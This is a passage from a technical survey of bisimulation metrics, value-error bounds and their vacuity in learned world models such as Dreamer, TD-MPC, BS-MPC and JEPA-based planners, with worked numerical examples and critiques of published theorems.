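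Their main test, run with $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten seeds, had 200 states in 20 groups of bisimilar states. One action moved the agent to the next group, and the other sent it back to the start. Only the last group gave a reward. Small values of $\alpha$ slowed learning but made it steadier and gave more accurate distances. All the plotted values below 1 led to a nearly optimal grouping, while with $\alpha = 1$ the grouping kept changing. With few iterations per round, the method succeeded when it reused the previous distances and failed when it restarted from zero each time. The theory correctly predicted which choices would make learning steadier, but its guarantee was vacuous even in this test. At the cluster radius used, 0.1, the merging term of the bound alone is 360, although no value exceeds 10.

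The experiments used the Sinkhorn distance instead of the Wasserstein distance because it is faster to compute. The Sinkhorn distance favours transport plans that spread probability widely, and it is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance. As the preference for spreading grows, the plan approaches the independent draws of MICo, so Kemertas and Jepson can treat MICo and the ordinary metric as two ends of one family. Every metric in the family has a unique fixed point and satisfies the same value bounds. With a fixed cluster radius, the choice of metric had almost no effect on policy performance, but metrics that gave larger distances produced more clusters. When the agent was limited to 30 clusters, these metrics led to worse policies, especially if transitions were very random.

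### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns offline has only stored data. The data no longer change with the policy, but the agent cannot try actions missing from the data to find out what happens.

Suppose the data show $s$ leading to $u$ and $t$ leading to $v$, with equal rewards, but contain no transitions from $u$ or $v$. The loss trains the latent distance between $s$ and $t$ to equal $\gamma$ times the distance between $u$ and $v$, which the data do not determine. An encoder that merges $s$ with $t$ and $u$ with $v$ has zero loss on this pair. If the reward is 1 at every step from $u$ onward and 0 from $v$ onward, the true distance between $s$ and $t$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 99. An agent that could act in the environment would soon visit $u$ and $v$ and correct the error.

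In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) find that missing transitions are a main reason bisimulation methods that work online do badly offline. To keep the encoder from overfitting to incomplete data, they train it with an expectile, a variant of the mean that weights errors above and below the estimate differently. They also find that reward scale matters, because bisimulation distances grow in proportion to rewards. Very small rewards push the encodings together, while large ones can require distances that a bounded latent space such as SimSR's cannot represent. With an expectile and suitably scaled rewards, both MICo and SimSR performed better on standard offline benchmarks.

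Offline value learning can diverge even with a fixed policy and a fixed encoder. Suppose the agent estimates values as a weight $w$ times a single feature, which is 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$. The data contain only the transition from $x$ to $y$, which has zero reward. Each update fits the value of $x$ to the discounted value of $y$, which replaces $w$ with $2\gamma w$, so $w$ almost doubles each time at $\gamma = 0.99$.

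Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, show that a bisimulation-based encoder can prevent this. They use a kernel like that of Castro and colleagues, but for state-action pairs under a fixed target policy. A short calculation shows why it helps. Let the rows of $\Psi$ be the features of the pairs in the data, and let the rows of $\Psi'$ be the expected features of the pairs that follow them. If the features satisfy the kernel equation exactly, then

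$$\Psi\Psi^\top = K + \gamma\,\Psi'\Psi'^\top,$$

where $K$ measures how similar the rewards are and has no negative eigenvalues. Let $A$ be the matrix that turns target values into least-squares weights, so that $A\Psi = I$ if the features are linearly independent on the data. Each round of fitting multiplies the old weights by $\gamma M$, with $M = A\Psi'$, and adds a constant. Multiplying the kernel equation by $A$ on the left and $A^\top$ on the right gives

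$$I = AKA^\top + \gamma MM^\top.$$

So $\gamma MM^\top$ has no eigenvalue above 1, and $\gamma M$ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $\sqrt\gamma$. Since $\sqrt\gamma < 1$, the weights converge however unevenly the data cover the process. The features 1 and 2 in the example violate the kernel equation, which would require $1 = K + 4\gamma$ with $K \ge 0$.

The calculation guarantees that the weights converge, but not that the values are correct. If the data don't include what happens after $y$, the weights still converge, but the data don't support the value they assign to $y$. Pavse and colleagues also report lower value errors than other methods in their tests. Their setting avoids the main difficulty of joint training because the target policy never changes. A trained encoder also satisfies the kernel equation only approximately.

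## What can be checked from data

An agent cannot determine the global losses from data, because they include states it has never visited. But it can estimate the local losses, which are its model's average errors on the states it does visit, and some value bounds require only these. Those bounds apply to typical values under one policy and do not limit how much better another policy could be.

### Averaging over the states a policy visits

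Let $\xi$ be the long-run distribution of states and actions under a latent policy $\bar\pi$, so that $\xi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$. Gelada and colleagues define the local losses as

$$L_R^{\xi} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P^{\xi} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\, W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

Their Lemma 3 then bounds the average value error by the same expression as in the global case:

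$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\big|Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a) - \bar Q^{\bar\pi}(\phi(s),a)\big| \le \frac{L_R^{\xi} + \gamma K_V L_P^{\xi}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof is the global argument with averages in place of maxima. The average error $e$ is at most $L_R^\xi + \gamma K_V L_P^\xi$ plus $\gamma$ times the average error at the next state. If we draw the current state from $\xi$, the next state also has distribution $\xi$, so this last term is at most $\gamma e$. This step works only if the data come from $\bar\pi$.

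A small average can hide a large error in a rare state. A state contributes its error times $\xi(s)$ to the average, so its own error can be as large as the average divided by $\xi(s)$. The bound of Gelada and colleagues for a particular pair of states therefore contains the visit frequencies:

$$|V^{\bar\pi}(s_1) - V^{\bar\pi}(s_2)| \le K_V\,\bar d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big) + \frac{L_R^{\xi} + \gamma K_V L_P^{\xi}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

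For a state that the policy visits once in 1,000 steps, the factor is 1,000. With $L_R^\xi = 0.001$, $L_P^\xi = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error is at most 0.1, but this state adds 100 to the bound, and 100 is the whole range of values.

Errors in rare states can be that large. Suppose an agent enters state $s$ about once in ten million steps and then stays there for 10,000 steps on average. It then spends about a thousandth of its time in $s$. If the model's reward is wrong by 1 in $s$ and correct everywhere else, the local reward loss is 0.001 and the value error in $s$ is 99. If the agent spent the same share of its time in $s$ but always left after one step, the error would be about 1.

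In a continuous state space, a single state usually has probability zero, which makes the bound undefined. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange and colleagues) replaces it with a bound that holds for most states. By Markov's inequality, if the average value error is $x$, the error exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ on at most a share $2x/\varepsilon$ of visits. The values of two states drawn from $\xi$ therefore differ by at most $K_V$ times their latent distance plus $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $4x/\varepsilon$. For $x = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound fails for at most 4 percent of pairs.

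### Accurate predictions with a poor policy

Small local losses do not bound policy loss. Suppose that in the start state, action $a$ leads to a state $u$ that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and action $b$ leads to a state $v$ that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Both actions give an immediate reward of 0. The agent has never tried $b$, and its model is correct except that it assigns $v$ a reward of 0.

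The best policy in this model takes $a$, so the agent never visits $v$. Both local losses are zero, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the model's value for the start state, 49.5, is exactly right for this policy. But the agent could earn 99, the maximum, by taking $b$, and more data from its own policy will never correct the model. The global reward loss is 1, which makes the policy-loss bound of Gelada and colleagues 200, a true but vacuous bound.

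A model can also be too optimistic about a branch. In an example from *Deep SPI*, all rewards in one region are negative, but the model assigns one of its latent states a reward of 20. The policy that collects the data almost never takes the action that leads there, so the mistake barely affects the losses. The policy that is optimal in the model always takes that action. An agent that follows it soon collects data that contradict the model and can correct the mistake, but only after its behaviour has become worse.

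In another example from the same paper, the encoder merges two states in which the current policy does equally well. A rarely used action gives a reward of 2 in the first state and $-2/\varepsilon$ in the second, and the agent reaches the second with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the action's average reward is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. If the agent has tried the action only five times, there is a 59 percent chance that all five tries were in the first state, in which case the action looks better than it is.

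Delgrange and colleagues respond by limiting how far the policy may move in one update. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which an update raises the probability of any action, and let $N$ be the average episode length. If $C < 1/\gamma$, losses on the old policy's data also bound the model's error for the new policy. The new policy's true return and its return in the model differ by at most

$$N\,\frac{L_R^{\xi}/\gamma + K_V L_P^{\xi}}{1/C - \gamma}.$$

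At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must be below 1.0101, so an action's probability may rise by only about 1 percent of its current value.

The new policy is certain to be better only if its predicted improvement exceeds the sum of the error bounds for the old and new policies. With episodes of 100 steps on average, $C = 1.005$, $L_R^\xi = 0.001$ and $L_P^\xi = 0$, this sum is 30. But the theorem also limits how much the update may lower any probability, here to 0.5 percent. A change that small cannot raise the value by more than 25, so the theorem cannot guarantee any improvement unless the reward loss $L_R^\xi$ is below about 0.0008.

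### Testing a fixed model on fresh data

Because the local losses are averages, an agent can estimate them from a sample. It first fixes the encoder and the latent model, then runs $\bar\pi$ to collect new transitions and averages the errors on them. For $n$ independent samples of a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample average within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.014.

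At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value bound multiplies the reward loss by 100, so this margin becomes 1.4 in value, where values can be as large as 100. The transition loss can require a much more accurate estimate, because its factor $\gamma K_V/(1-\gamma)$ can be as large as 9,900, which turns the same margin into 134. Reducing that to 1.4 takes about 98 million samples.

The test data have to be fresh because a large network can memorise its training transitions and have no error on them, whatever it predicts elsewhere. An agent can use one test set to choose among a limited number of finished models. For $M$ models, $\ln(2M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ in the margin, so choosing the best of 1,000 raises the margin only from 0.014 to 0.023. This correction does not cover gradient training on the test set, because such training searches a continuum of encoders.

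The sampled transitions also need to be independent, because consecutive steps of one run resemble each other. The agent enters the rare state $s$ once in ten million steps, so a run of 10,000 steps that starts elsewhere has about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching it, and the measured reward loss will almost certainly be zero. If the agent instead took one transition from each of 10,000 separate, very long runs, about ten of those transitions would come from $s$.

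The transition loss is also difficult to estimate because it compares two distributions, while the agent usually observes only one next state for each state and action, since it cannot return to the same state and try again. In a random environment, measuring the distance between the predicted distribution and that single outcome overestimates the loss. Suppose the next latent point is equally likely to be either of two points at distance 1, and the model predicts exactly that. The true loss is zero, but the measured loss is always 0.5, because half of the predicted probability is on the point that did not occur.

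More data do not help, because 0.5 is the correct average of what the agent measures. The Wasserstein distance is convex, so the average distance from the model's prediction to single outcomes is at least the distance to their distribution. The estimate is therefore safe to use in a bound, but it can be large even when the model is perfect. In a deterministic environment, the estimate is exact because each state and action has only one outcome.

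### Measured losses in discrete latent models

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, apply this kind of test. They start with a policy trained by standard deep reinforcement learning, then train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to turn each state into a binary code. Training also produces a model of transitions and rewards over the codes, and a distilled policy that imitates the original but takes only the code as input. The latent model is small enough for model checking, which computes quantities such as the probability that the agent fails before an episode ends, but the guarantees apply only to the distilled policy.

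With a discrete latent space, an algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constants from the latent model, so they don't have to be guessed. Any two distinct codes are at distance 1, so the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. The estimated transition loss is then the average of $1 - \bar P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s),a)$, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next.

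Gelada and colleagues had proved a link to the bisimulation metric only for global losses and suspected that a local version exists. Delgrange and colleagues supply one. With the on-policy metric scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between a state and its own code is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi}\big[d_{\bar\pi}(s,\phi(s))\big] \le L_R^{\xi} + \frac{\gamma K_R L_P^{\xi}}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

The distance between two states with the same code is at most the right-hand side times $1/\xi(s_1) + 1/\xi(s_2)$. If rewards have a range of 1, $K_R$ and $K_P$ are each at most 1, so the factor multiplying $L_P^\xi$ is at most 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

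Their bound on value error can fail, but using the full range of latent values for $K_V$ corrects it. They scale rewards to lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ and allow $K_V$ to be the largest absolute latent reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is at most 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But latent values can run from $-50$ to 50, a range of 100. Suppose the environment has a single state with a reward of $1/2$ at every step, and at each step the model predicts a 0.001 chance of moving to a state where the reward is $-1/2$ forever. The value error is 9.0, while the bound with $K_V = 50$ is 4.95.

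The number of samples needed does not depend on how many states the environment has. Delgrange and colleagues require 33,424 steps to estimate both losses to within 0.01 with 99.5 percent confidence. Their formula applies Hoeffding's inequality to the steps of one run, which are correlated, so strictly it needs an adjustment. Estimating the value bound to within 1 takes about 334 million steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K_V = 100$.

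In tests on five small control tasks, with codes of 9 to 16 bits, the reward loss stayed low, but the transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. The paper describes these values as bounds on the bisimulation distance and the value difference. That description omits the factors in the bounds, which can multiply the transition loss by 99 for the distance and by 9,900 for the value.

Training was also delicate. Without special measures, the encoder soon collapsed and mapped every state to the same code.

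Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replaced the variational objective with one based on optimal transport, which contains the local losses directly. The new method avoided the collapse and distilled policies up to ten times faster. It also dropped the assumption that the bits of the next code are independent. That assumption alone can cause a large transition loss. In one example, the next code is 100 with probability 1/2, and 010 and 011 with probability 1/4 each. The best model with independent bits gives these codes probabilities of 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so its total variation error is 0.56.

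The table shows the results at $\gamma = 0.99$. The value gap is the measured difference between the true and latent values of the start state. The last column gives the bound on the average value error, computed with the worst-case constant $K_V = 100$.

| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Value gap at start | Value-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 4,000 |
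| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 3,800 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 6,400 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1,300 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 5,300 |

Two values can differ by at most 100, so every bound in the table is vacuous, even though the measured gaps are small. Computing $K_V$ from the latent model could lower the bounds, but they would fall below 100 only if the latent values spanned less than about 7.5 in LunarLander and 2.5 in CartPole.

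The bounds for model checking are vacuous as well. In LunarLander, the latent model gives a discounted probability of 0.07 that the agent fails to land safely before the episode ends, but the guarantee allows an error of up to 13.

Most of the measured transition loss is probably real. Delgrange and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the true loss would often be lower, because the estimate rises with the randomness of the latent model. But motion in these tasks is deterministic or nearly so, which makes the estimate exact or close to it. The latent model is still random because each latent code covers many states. Suppose a car crosses a cell in four steps, so that it stays in the cell three times out of four. The model can only predict a 75 percent chance of staying, and its average error is 0.375. Since the car's motion is deterministic, this error comes entirely from the encoder, which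 has discarded the car's position within the cell.

### Bounds that include the choice of encoder

A test on fresh data measures a finished model but does not show how much data training needs. A bound that shows this has to hold for every encoder that training might have chosen. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove such a bound for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. A JEPA trains an encoder and a predictor together so that the predicted next latent point matches the encoding of the next observation. It does not predict pixels or rewards, so the agent plans towards the encoding of a goal.

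The bound is on planning regret instead of value error. Planning regret is the chance of reaching the goal with the best plan minus the chance with the plan the model selects, so it is at most 1. The bound assumes independent training samples, latent vectors of fixed length with bounded coordinates, and a training loss with an extra term that discourages collapse. For plans of more than one step, it also assumes deterministic transitions.

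With this loss, training amounts to approximating a matrix for each action. The entry for observations $x$ and $x^+$ measures how often $x^+$ follows $x$, relative to how common each one is. A latent space with $k$ dimensions can capture at most $k$ of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. For a plan of $T$ steps, the regret is at most

$$2cT\sqrt{\max_a \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2(a) + \text{sample error}},$$

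where $c$ is 1 if all observations are equally likely and larger otherwise.

The sum is the approximation error, and it falls as $k$ grows. The sample error rises with $k$. One part of it is

$$\big(8k\kappa^2 + 2k^2\kappa^4\big)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \delta\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\kappa$ limits the size of each coordinate. The other part depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks could fit random signs. If they can fit any pattern of signs on the training data, this part does not shrink.

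For fixed $\kappa$ and large $k$, doubling the dimension roughly quadruples the first factor, so keeping the square-root term the same size takes about 16 times as much data. Cui and colleagues treat pixel prediction as the extreme case, with no approximation error and the largest sample error. In their simulation of a moving point, predicting latent points and predicting observations worked about equally well for short tasks, but latent prediction was better for long tasks with noisy observations. This result fits the trade-off, but they did not test how the best $k$ changes with the amount of data.

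The multi-step bound allows almost no compression. If transitions are deterministic, every nonzero singular value is 1, and there is one for each possible next observation. With 1,000 possible next observations and 50 latent dimensions, the approximation error is 950, and the bound on regret is at least 61 for each step of the plan. Even with 999 dimensions and unlimited data, it is at least 2 per step. The bound can be informative only if the latent space has at least as many dimensions as there are possible next observations, and there are far too many possible camera images for that.

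As printed, the bound also contains an additive constant of at least 1, which would make it vacuous for any $k$ and $n$. The constant seems unnecessary, because combining the paper's earlier theorems gives the bound without it. A gap remains because the theory uses the best encoder and predictor for each action separately, while a world model uses one encoder for all actions. The best encoder for one action may have a much larger approximation error for another.

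## Guarantees for the world models now in use

Most current world models are trained without a bisimulation loss, but their training losses partly match the error terms in the value bounds. How well they match depends on the design. Dreamer learns latent dynamics by maximum likelihood, TD-MPC plans a few steps ahead and then relies on a learned value function, and joint-embedding models learn to predict latent points without using rewards.

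### Dreamer

Dreamer trains its policy on trajectories imagined in a latent space. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) builds on DreamerV3 and describes its parts. A recurrent network keeps a memory $h_t$ of earlier latent states and actions. An encoder uses this memory and the current image $o_t$ to compute a distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ over a latent variable $z_t$. A transition predictor learns to match $q$ with a distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ computed from the memory alone. Other networks predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image.

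The reward loss controls the local reward error, and the KL divergence between $q$ and $p$ controls the transition error in total variation. The total variation bound needs no Lipschitz constant, so these two losses cover both of its error terms, at least on average over the stored data. The image loss does not correspond to any term in the bound. It keeps information in the latent space, including background details that do not affect value.

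The KL loss stops reducing the divergence long before it is small enough for the bound to be informative. DreamerV3 counts any divergence below 1 as 1, so the loss has no gradient below that point. This keeps the encoder from discarding information merely to make the next state easier to predict. But a divergence of 1 can be a large error. If one latent outcome always occurs and the model gives it a probability of 0.37, the divergence is about 1, and the model assigns the other 63 percent to outcomes that never occur. Sun and colleagues use a discount factor of about 0.997. At that value, the bound is informative only for divergences below about 0.00002, even if the reward predictions are perfect.

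The bound still applies over the full discounted horizon, even though imagined trajectories are 15 steps long. At $\gamma = 0.997$, the first 15 steps account for 4.4 percent of the discounted weight, and a critic estimates the return from later steps. The critic also learns from imagined trajectories, so it learns values under the latent model, which include errors accumulated over the full horizon.

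### A bisimulation term in a recurrent model

Sun and colleagues remove the image decoder from DreamerV3. They hide half of each image sequence behind random blocks, encode both the masked and the full sequence, and train the two latent states to agree. They also add a bisimulation loss:

$$\Big(d(s_i, s_j^m) - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, d(\hat s_{i+1}, \hat s_{j+1}^m)\Big)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, $m$ marks a state from the masked sequence, and the hats mark next states sampled from the model.

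The method draws the two next states independently, as MICo does, so random predictions give even identical states a positive target distance. DreamerV3's KL threshold allows much of this randomness. As in SimSR, the range of the cosine distance is also far too small for the correct distances, which can reach 333 at this discount factor. The term can shape the latent space, but its distances do not bound differences in value.

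Sun and colleagues rely for convergence on the uniqueness theorem of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, which requires the model's predictions to stay within a compact state space. They acknowledge that they cannot ensure this when the images contain unpredictable noise. They add masking because they expect the bisimulation term to leave some of the noise in the latent space. Their theorem on masking applies only to masks that hide just noise, but random masks also hide information the task needs.

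The paper illustrates the leftover noise with two states that contain irrelevant coordinates and yet satisfy the bisimulation equation to within 0.001. However, the printed numbers are cosine similarities. With cosine distances, the equation is off by 0.059, well above the paper's tolerance of 0.01. A background that never changes is a simpler example. If two observations differ only in such a background, their latent distance can stay at $x$ from one step to the next. The equation is then off by only $(1-\gamma)x$, which is 0.0009 for $x = 0.3$. The correct distance is zero, but the loss hardly penalises the error.

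In robot tasks with photographs of homes as backgrounds, the full method scored 278 at turning a faucet, against 138 for DreamerV3. At lifting a cube, it scored 284, against 274 for the best competing method, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues also removed each component in turn on control tasks with video backgrounds, using three seeds. Training with the bisimulation term but without masking often gave the worst results and did not produce an acceptable policy for a simple reaching task. Masking without the bisimulation term did about as well as the full method in nearly half the tasks. At swinging up a pole, however, the bisimulation term alone beat the full method, possibly because random masks can hide the thin pole.

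### TD-MPC and short plans

TD-MPC samples many short action sequences and predicts where each leads in the latent space. It scores a sequence by its predicted rewards plus a critic's value for the last latent point. *Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2024) lists TD-MPC's training losses: the squared reward error, the squared distance between the predicted and the encoded next state, and the critic's error in the Bellman equation. The reward and prediction losses are squared versions of the local losses of Gelada and colleagues. If a mean squared error is 0.0001, the mean absolute error is at most 0.01.

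A short plan needs less from the model than an infinite one. Take a deterministic environment, a plan of $H$ steps, and a latent model that does not stretch distances ($K_P = 1$). After $k$ steps, the predicted latent point is at most $kL_P$ from the correct one. Let $e_V$ be the critic's largest error on correctly encoded states, and let its value change by at most $K_Q$ per unit of latent distance. The predicted return of the plan is then wrong by at most

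$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\big(L_R + K_R\,k\,L_P\big) + \gamma^H\big(e_V + K_Q\,H\,L_P\big).$$

For five steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, with $K_R = 1$ and $K_Q = 100$, this bound is about $4.9\,L_R + 485\,L_P + 0.95\,e_V$. The bound for an infinite horizon was $100\,L_R + 9{,}900\,L_P$, so the model's errors can be about twenty times larger for the same contribution to the bound. But the bound now also includes almost all of the critic's error $e_V$, which can be as large as $100\rho$ if the Bellman error is $\rho$ in every state.

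None of TD-MPC's losses limits $K_Q$. Its successor TD-MPC2 normalises the latent vectors, which fixes their scale, but the value can still change abruptly between nearby points. The planner also searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted return, so it tends to select sequences whose return the model overestimates. Such sequences can exist even when the model's average error on stored data is small.

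Shimizu and Tomizuka's method, BS-MPC, adds DBC's bisimulation loss to these three losses. Its model is deterministic, so the transition term should be the distance between the two predicted points, but the printed loss contains its square. Consider two states that lead only to themselves, with rewards of 1 and 0. If their latent points differ along a single axis, a distance $x$ would have zero loss when

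$$x = 1 + 0.99\,x^2,$$

which has no real solution. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, the equation gives a distance of 0.11, although the correct one is 10. As printed, the term therefore captures little beyond differences in immediate reward when distances are small, and can push distances apart without limit when they are large.

BS-MPC also has a bound on the difference between a trajectory's return in the true process and in the merged one. For five steps at $\gamma = c = 0.99$, the bound is about $20{,}000\,\varepsilon + 19{,}000\,\mathcal{L}$, hardly better than the DBC bound it relies on. It contains the same confusion between the on-policy and all-actions metrics as the DBC bound, so it fails for the same states $x$ and $y$ with opposite optimal actions. It also assumes the true dynamics and rewards, so it doesn't account for the model errors that affect the planner.

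In experiments on 26 simulated control tasks, TD-MPC often collapsed after about a million steps, while BS-MPC kept improving, with its largest advantage on humanoid and dog robots. On ten tasks with camera images, the two were about equal. With driving videos in the background, BS-MPC did better on all five tasks tested. Shimizu and Tomizuka had to tune the weight of the bisimulation loss for each environment.

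BS-MPC differs from TD-MPC in more than its bisimulation metric loss, although the BS-MPC paper describes that loss as the only difference. According to the paper, TD-MPC encodes the first observation and trains on a chain of predictions, whereas BS-MPC encodes every observation and trains on single steps. This makes BS-MPC faster and could affect its stability, so the results do not isolate the effect of the metric.

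### Joint-embedding models

A JEPA's prediction loss controls the transition error, and a second loss keeps the encoder from collapsing. Without a reward loss, the agent usually plans by minimising $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the last predicted latent point and the encoded goal.

We can apply a value bound by treating the negative of this cost as the reward. The reward error is then zero, because the cost is defined as a function of the latent point alone. If no latent vector is longer than $B$, an error of $x$ in the predicted point changes the cost by at most $4Bx$. Accurate prediction therefore guarantees an accurate cost, but it doesn't guarantee that a low cost means the agent is close to its goal.

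*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found this failure in LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained from pixels, on a task with two rooms joined by a door. Even 75 steps ahead, the model's prediction error was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But latent distance stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart and shrank beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the planning objective. The agent reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away.

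Singh then kept the model fixed and replaced the cost with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two observations. Success at 100 steps rose to 98 percent. This estimate serves as a value function for reaching the goal, and it was 24 percent higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room. With the original authors' weights, however, the learned estimate reached only 34 percent success, while distance between positions decoded from the latent points reached 70 percent. The predictor with those weights was less accurate, and the learned estimate was unreliable on its predictions.

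Singh tested four trained models in one environment. Long-horizon success rose with how well latent distance ranked true distance, but not with prediction accuracy. Of the three models with a reported one-step error, the least accurate reached 80 percent of distant goals, the most accurate 26 percent, and the one in between 14 percent.

### JEPA-Bisim and the missing reward

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, add a bisimulation loss to a JEPA so that changes in the background do not disrupt planning. A frozen image network, such as DINOv2, turns an image into 196 patches of 384 numbers each. A trained encoder reduces each patch to 32 numbers, and a transformer $T$ predicts the next latent point. For two latent points $w$ and $w'$ with their recorded actions, the bisimulation loss is

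$$\Big(\|w - w'\| - \gamma\,\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\|\Big)^2.$$

It contains no reward. Toso and colleagues argue that similarity of transitions is enough to define which states are equivalent, and that leaving out the reward lets one model serve many tasks. But the exact metric then satisfies

$$d(s,t) = \gamma\,W_d\big(P^\pi_s, P^\pi_t\big).$$

The earlier limit on the largest distance is proportional to the largest difference in reward, which is zero here, so the only bounded solution puts every state at distance zero from every other. An encoder that maps all images to one point, with a predictor that always returns that point, brings both the prediction loss and the bisimulation loss to zero. Under sparse rewards the metric is zero only until the agent finds a reward, but here it stays zero whatever the agent experiences.

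Toso and colleagues also tried a reward predictor. Its loss quickly fell to almost zero, so they conclude that rewards add little. But bisimulation distances are nonzero only because of rewards, no matter how easy the rewards are to predict.

A separate loss on the spread of the latent points prevents the collapse. It first requires a minimum variance in every latent coordinate. Later in training, it switches to principal components, the directions in which the points vary most, and exempts the largest one. In DINOv2's features, that component mostly encodes background and layout, so the encoder can discard the background but must keep variation in other directions. The scale of the latent space therefore comes from this loss, not from a bisimulation metric.

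At high discount factors, the bisimulation loss mainly penalises changes in the distance between two trajectories from one step to the next, so it does little to remove a static background, as with Sun and colleagues' model. The new backgrounds also appeared only in testing, so training never compared two images that differed only in background. In a plot of three states under three backgrounds, the latent points still separated by background under the ordinary variance rule and grouped by state after the switch. This suggests that the change of variance rule was responsible for much of the background's removal.

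Their theorem concerns the expected cost $J_T$ of following a policy for $T$ steps, where each step costs the squared latent distance to the goal. If no latent vector is longer than $H_w$, then

$$|J_T(z) - J_T(z')| \le 8H_w T\, d_\pi(z,z').$$

The proof assumes that latent distances are within $\varepsilon$ of $d_\pi$ and that $\varepsilon \le d_\pi(z,z')$. Since $d_\pi$ is zero everywhere, $\varepsilon$ and all latent distances must also be zero. The theorem therefore holds only for an encoder that maps everything to one point, which gives every plan the same cost.

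Without the second assumption, the same proof gives the bound $4H_wT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at least the largest distance between any two latent points. This is no better than the bound that follows directly from the size of the latent space. Even with a nonzero metric, the theorem would compare only the costs of two starting points under the same policy. It would not bound the model's prediction error, the loss from choosing a poor plan, or the value under the task's own reward.

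JEPA-Bisim was still considerably robust to visual changes in experiments. In a maze with the original background, it reached 78 percent of goals, and DINO-WM, the model it builds on, reached 80 percent. Across five visual changes, DINO-WM's success rate fell by 21.5 percent on average, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1 percent. Training DINO-WM on varied backgrounds reduced its drop to 7.8 percent. Each rate comes from 50 episodes, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

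In a block-pushing task with little training data, JEPA-Bisim started with a lower success rate than DINO-WM, 36 percent against 48, but lost 7.8 percent of that rate on average, while DINO-WM lost 47.6 percent. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the bisimulation loss from the effects of the smaller latent space and the variance rule.

### When LeJEPA recovers the true variables

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA's encoder recovers the variables that generate the images, but they do not bound a value error. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give similar outputs for related images, such as successive video frames, while a penalty keeps the distribution of outputs close to a standard Gaussian.

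The theorem assumes $N$ independent Gaussian variables $z$ that change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. An unknown function turns $z$ into an image. Let $h(z)$ be the encoder's output for that image, also with $N$ coordinates. Among all encoders with exactly Gaussian outputs, the average of $\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2$ is smallest if and only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

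Since the variance of the outputs is fixed, minimising this distance means maximising the correlation between successive outputs. Any output can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and the part of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any nonlinear distortion therefore increases the loss. Klindt and colleagues also show that, among processes with independent variables, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only the Gaussian guarantees a linear result.

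If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the outputs have the right covariance, the mean squared recovery error is at most $D + D^2$, with $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.059 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.76 at $\rho = 0.99$. Slowly changing variables ($\rho$ near 1) therefore require a much smaller excess loss for the same guarantee.

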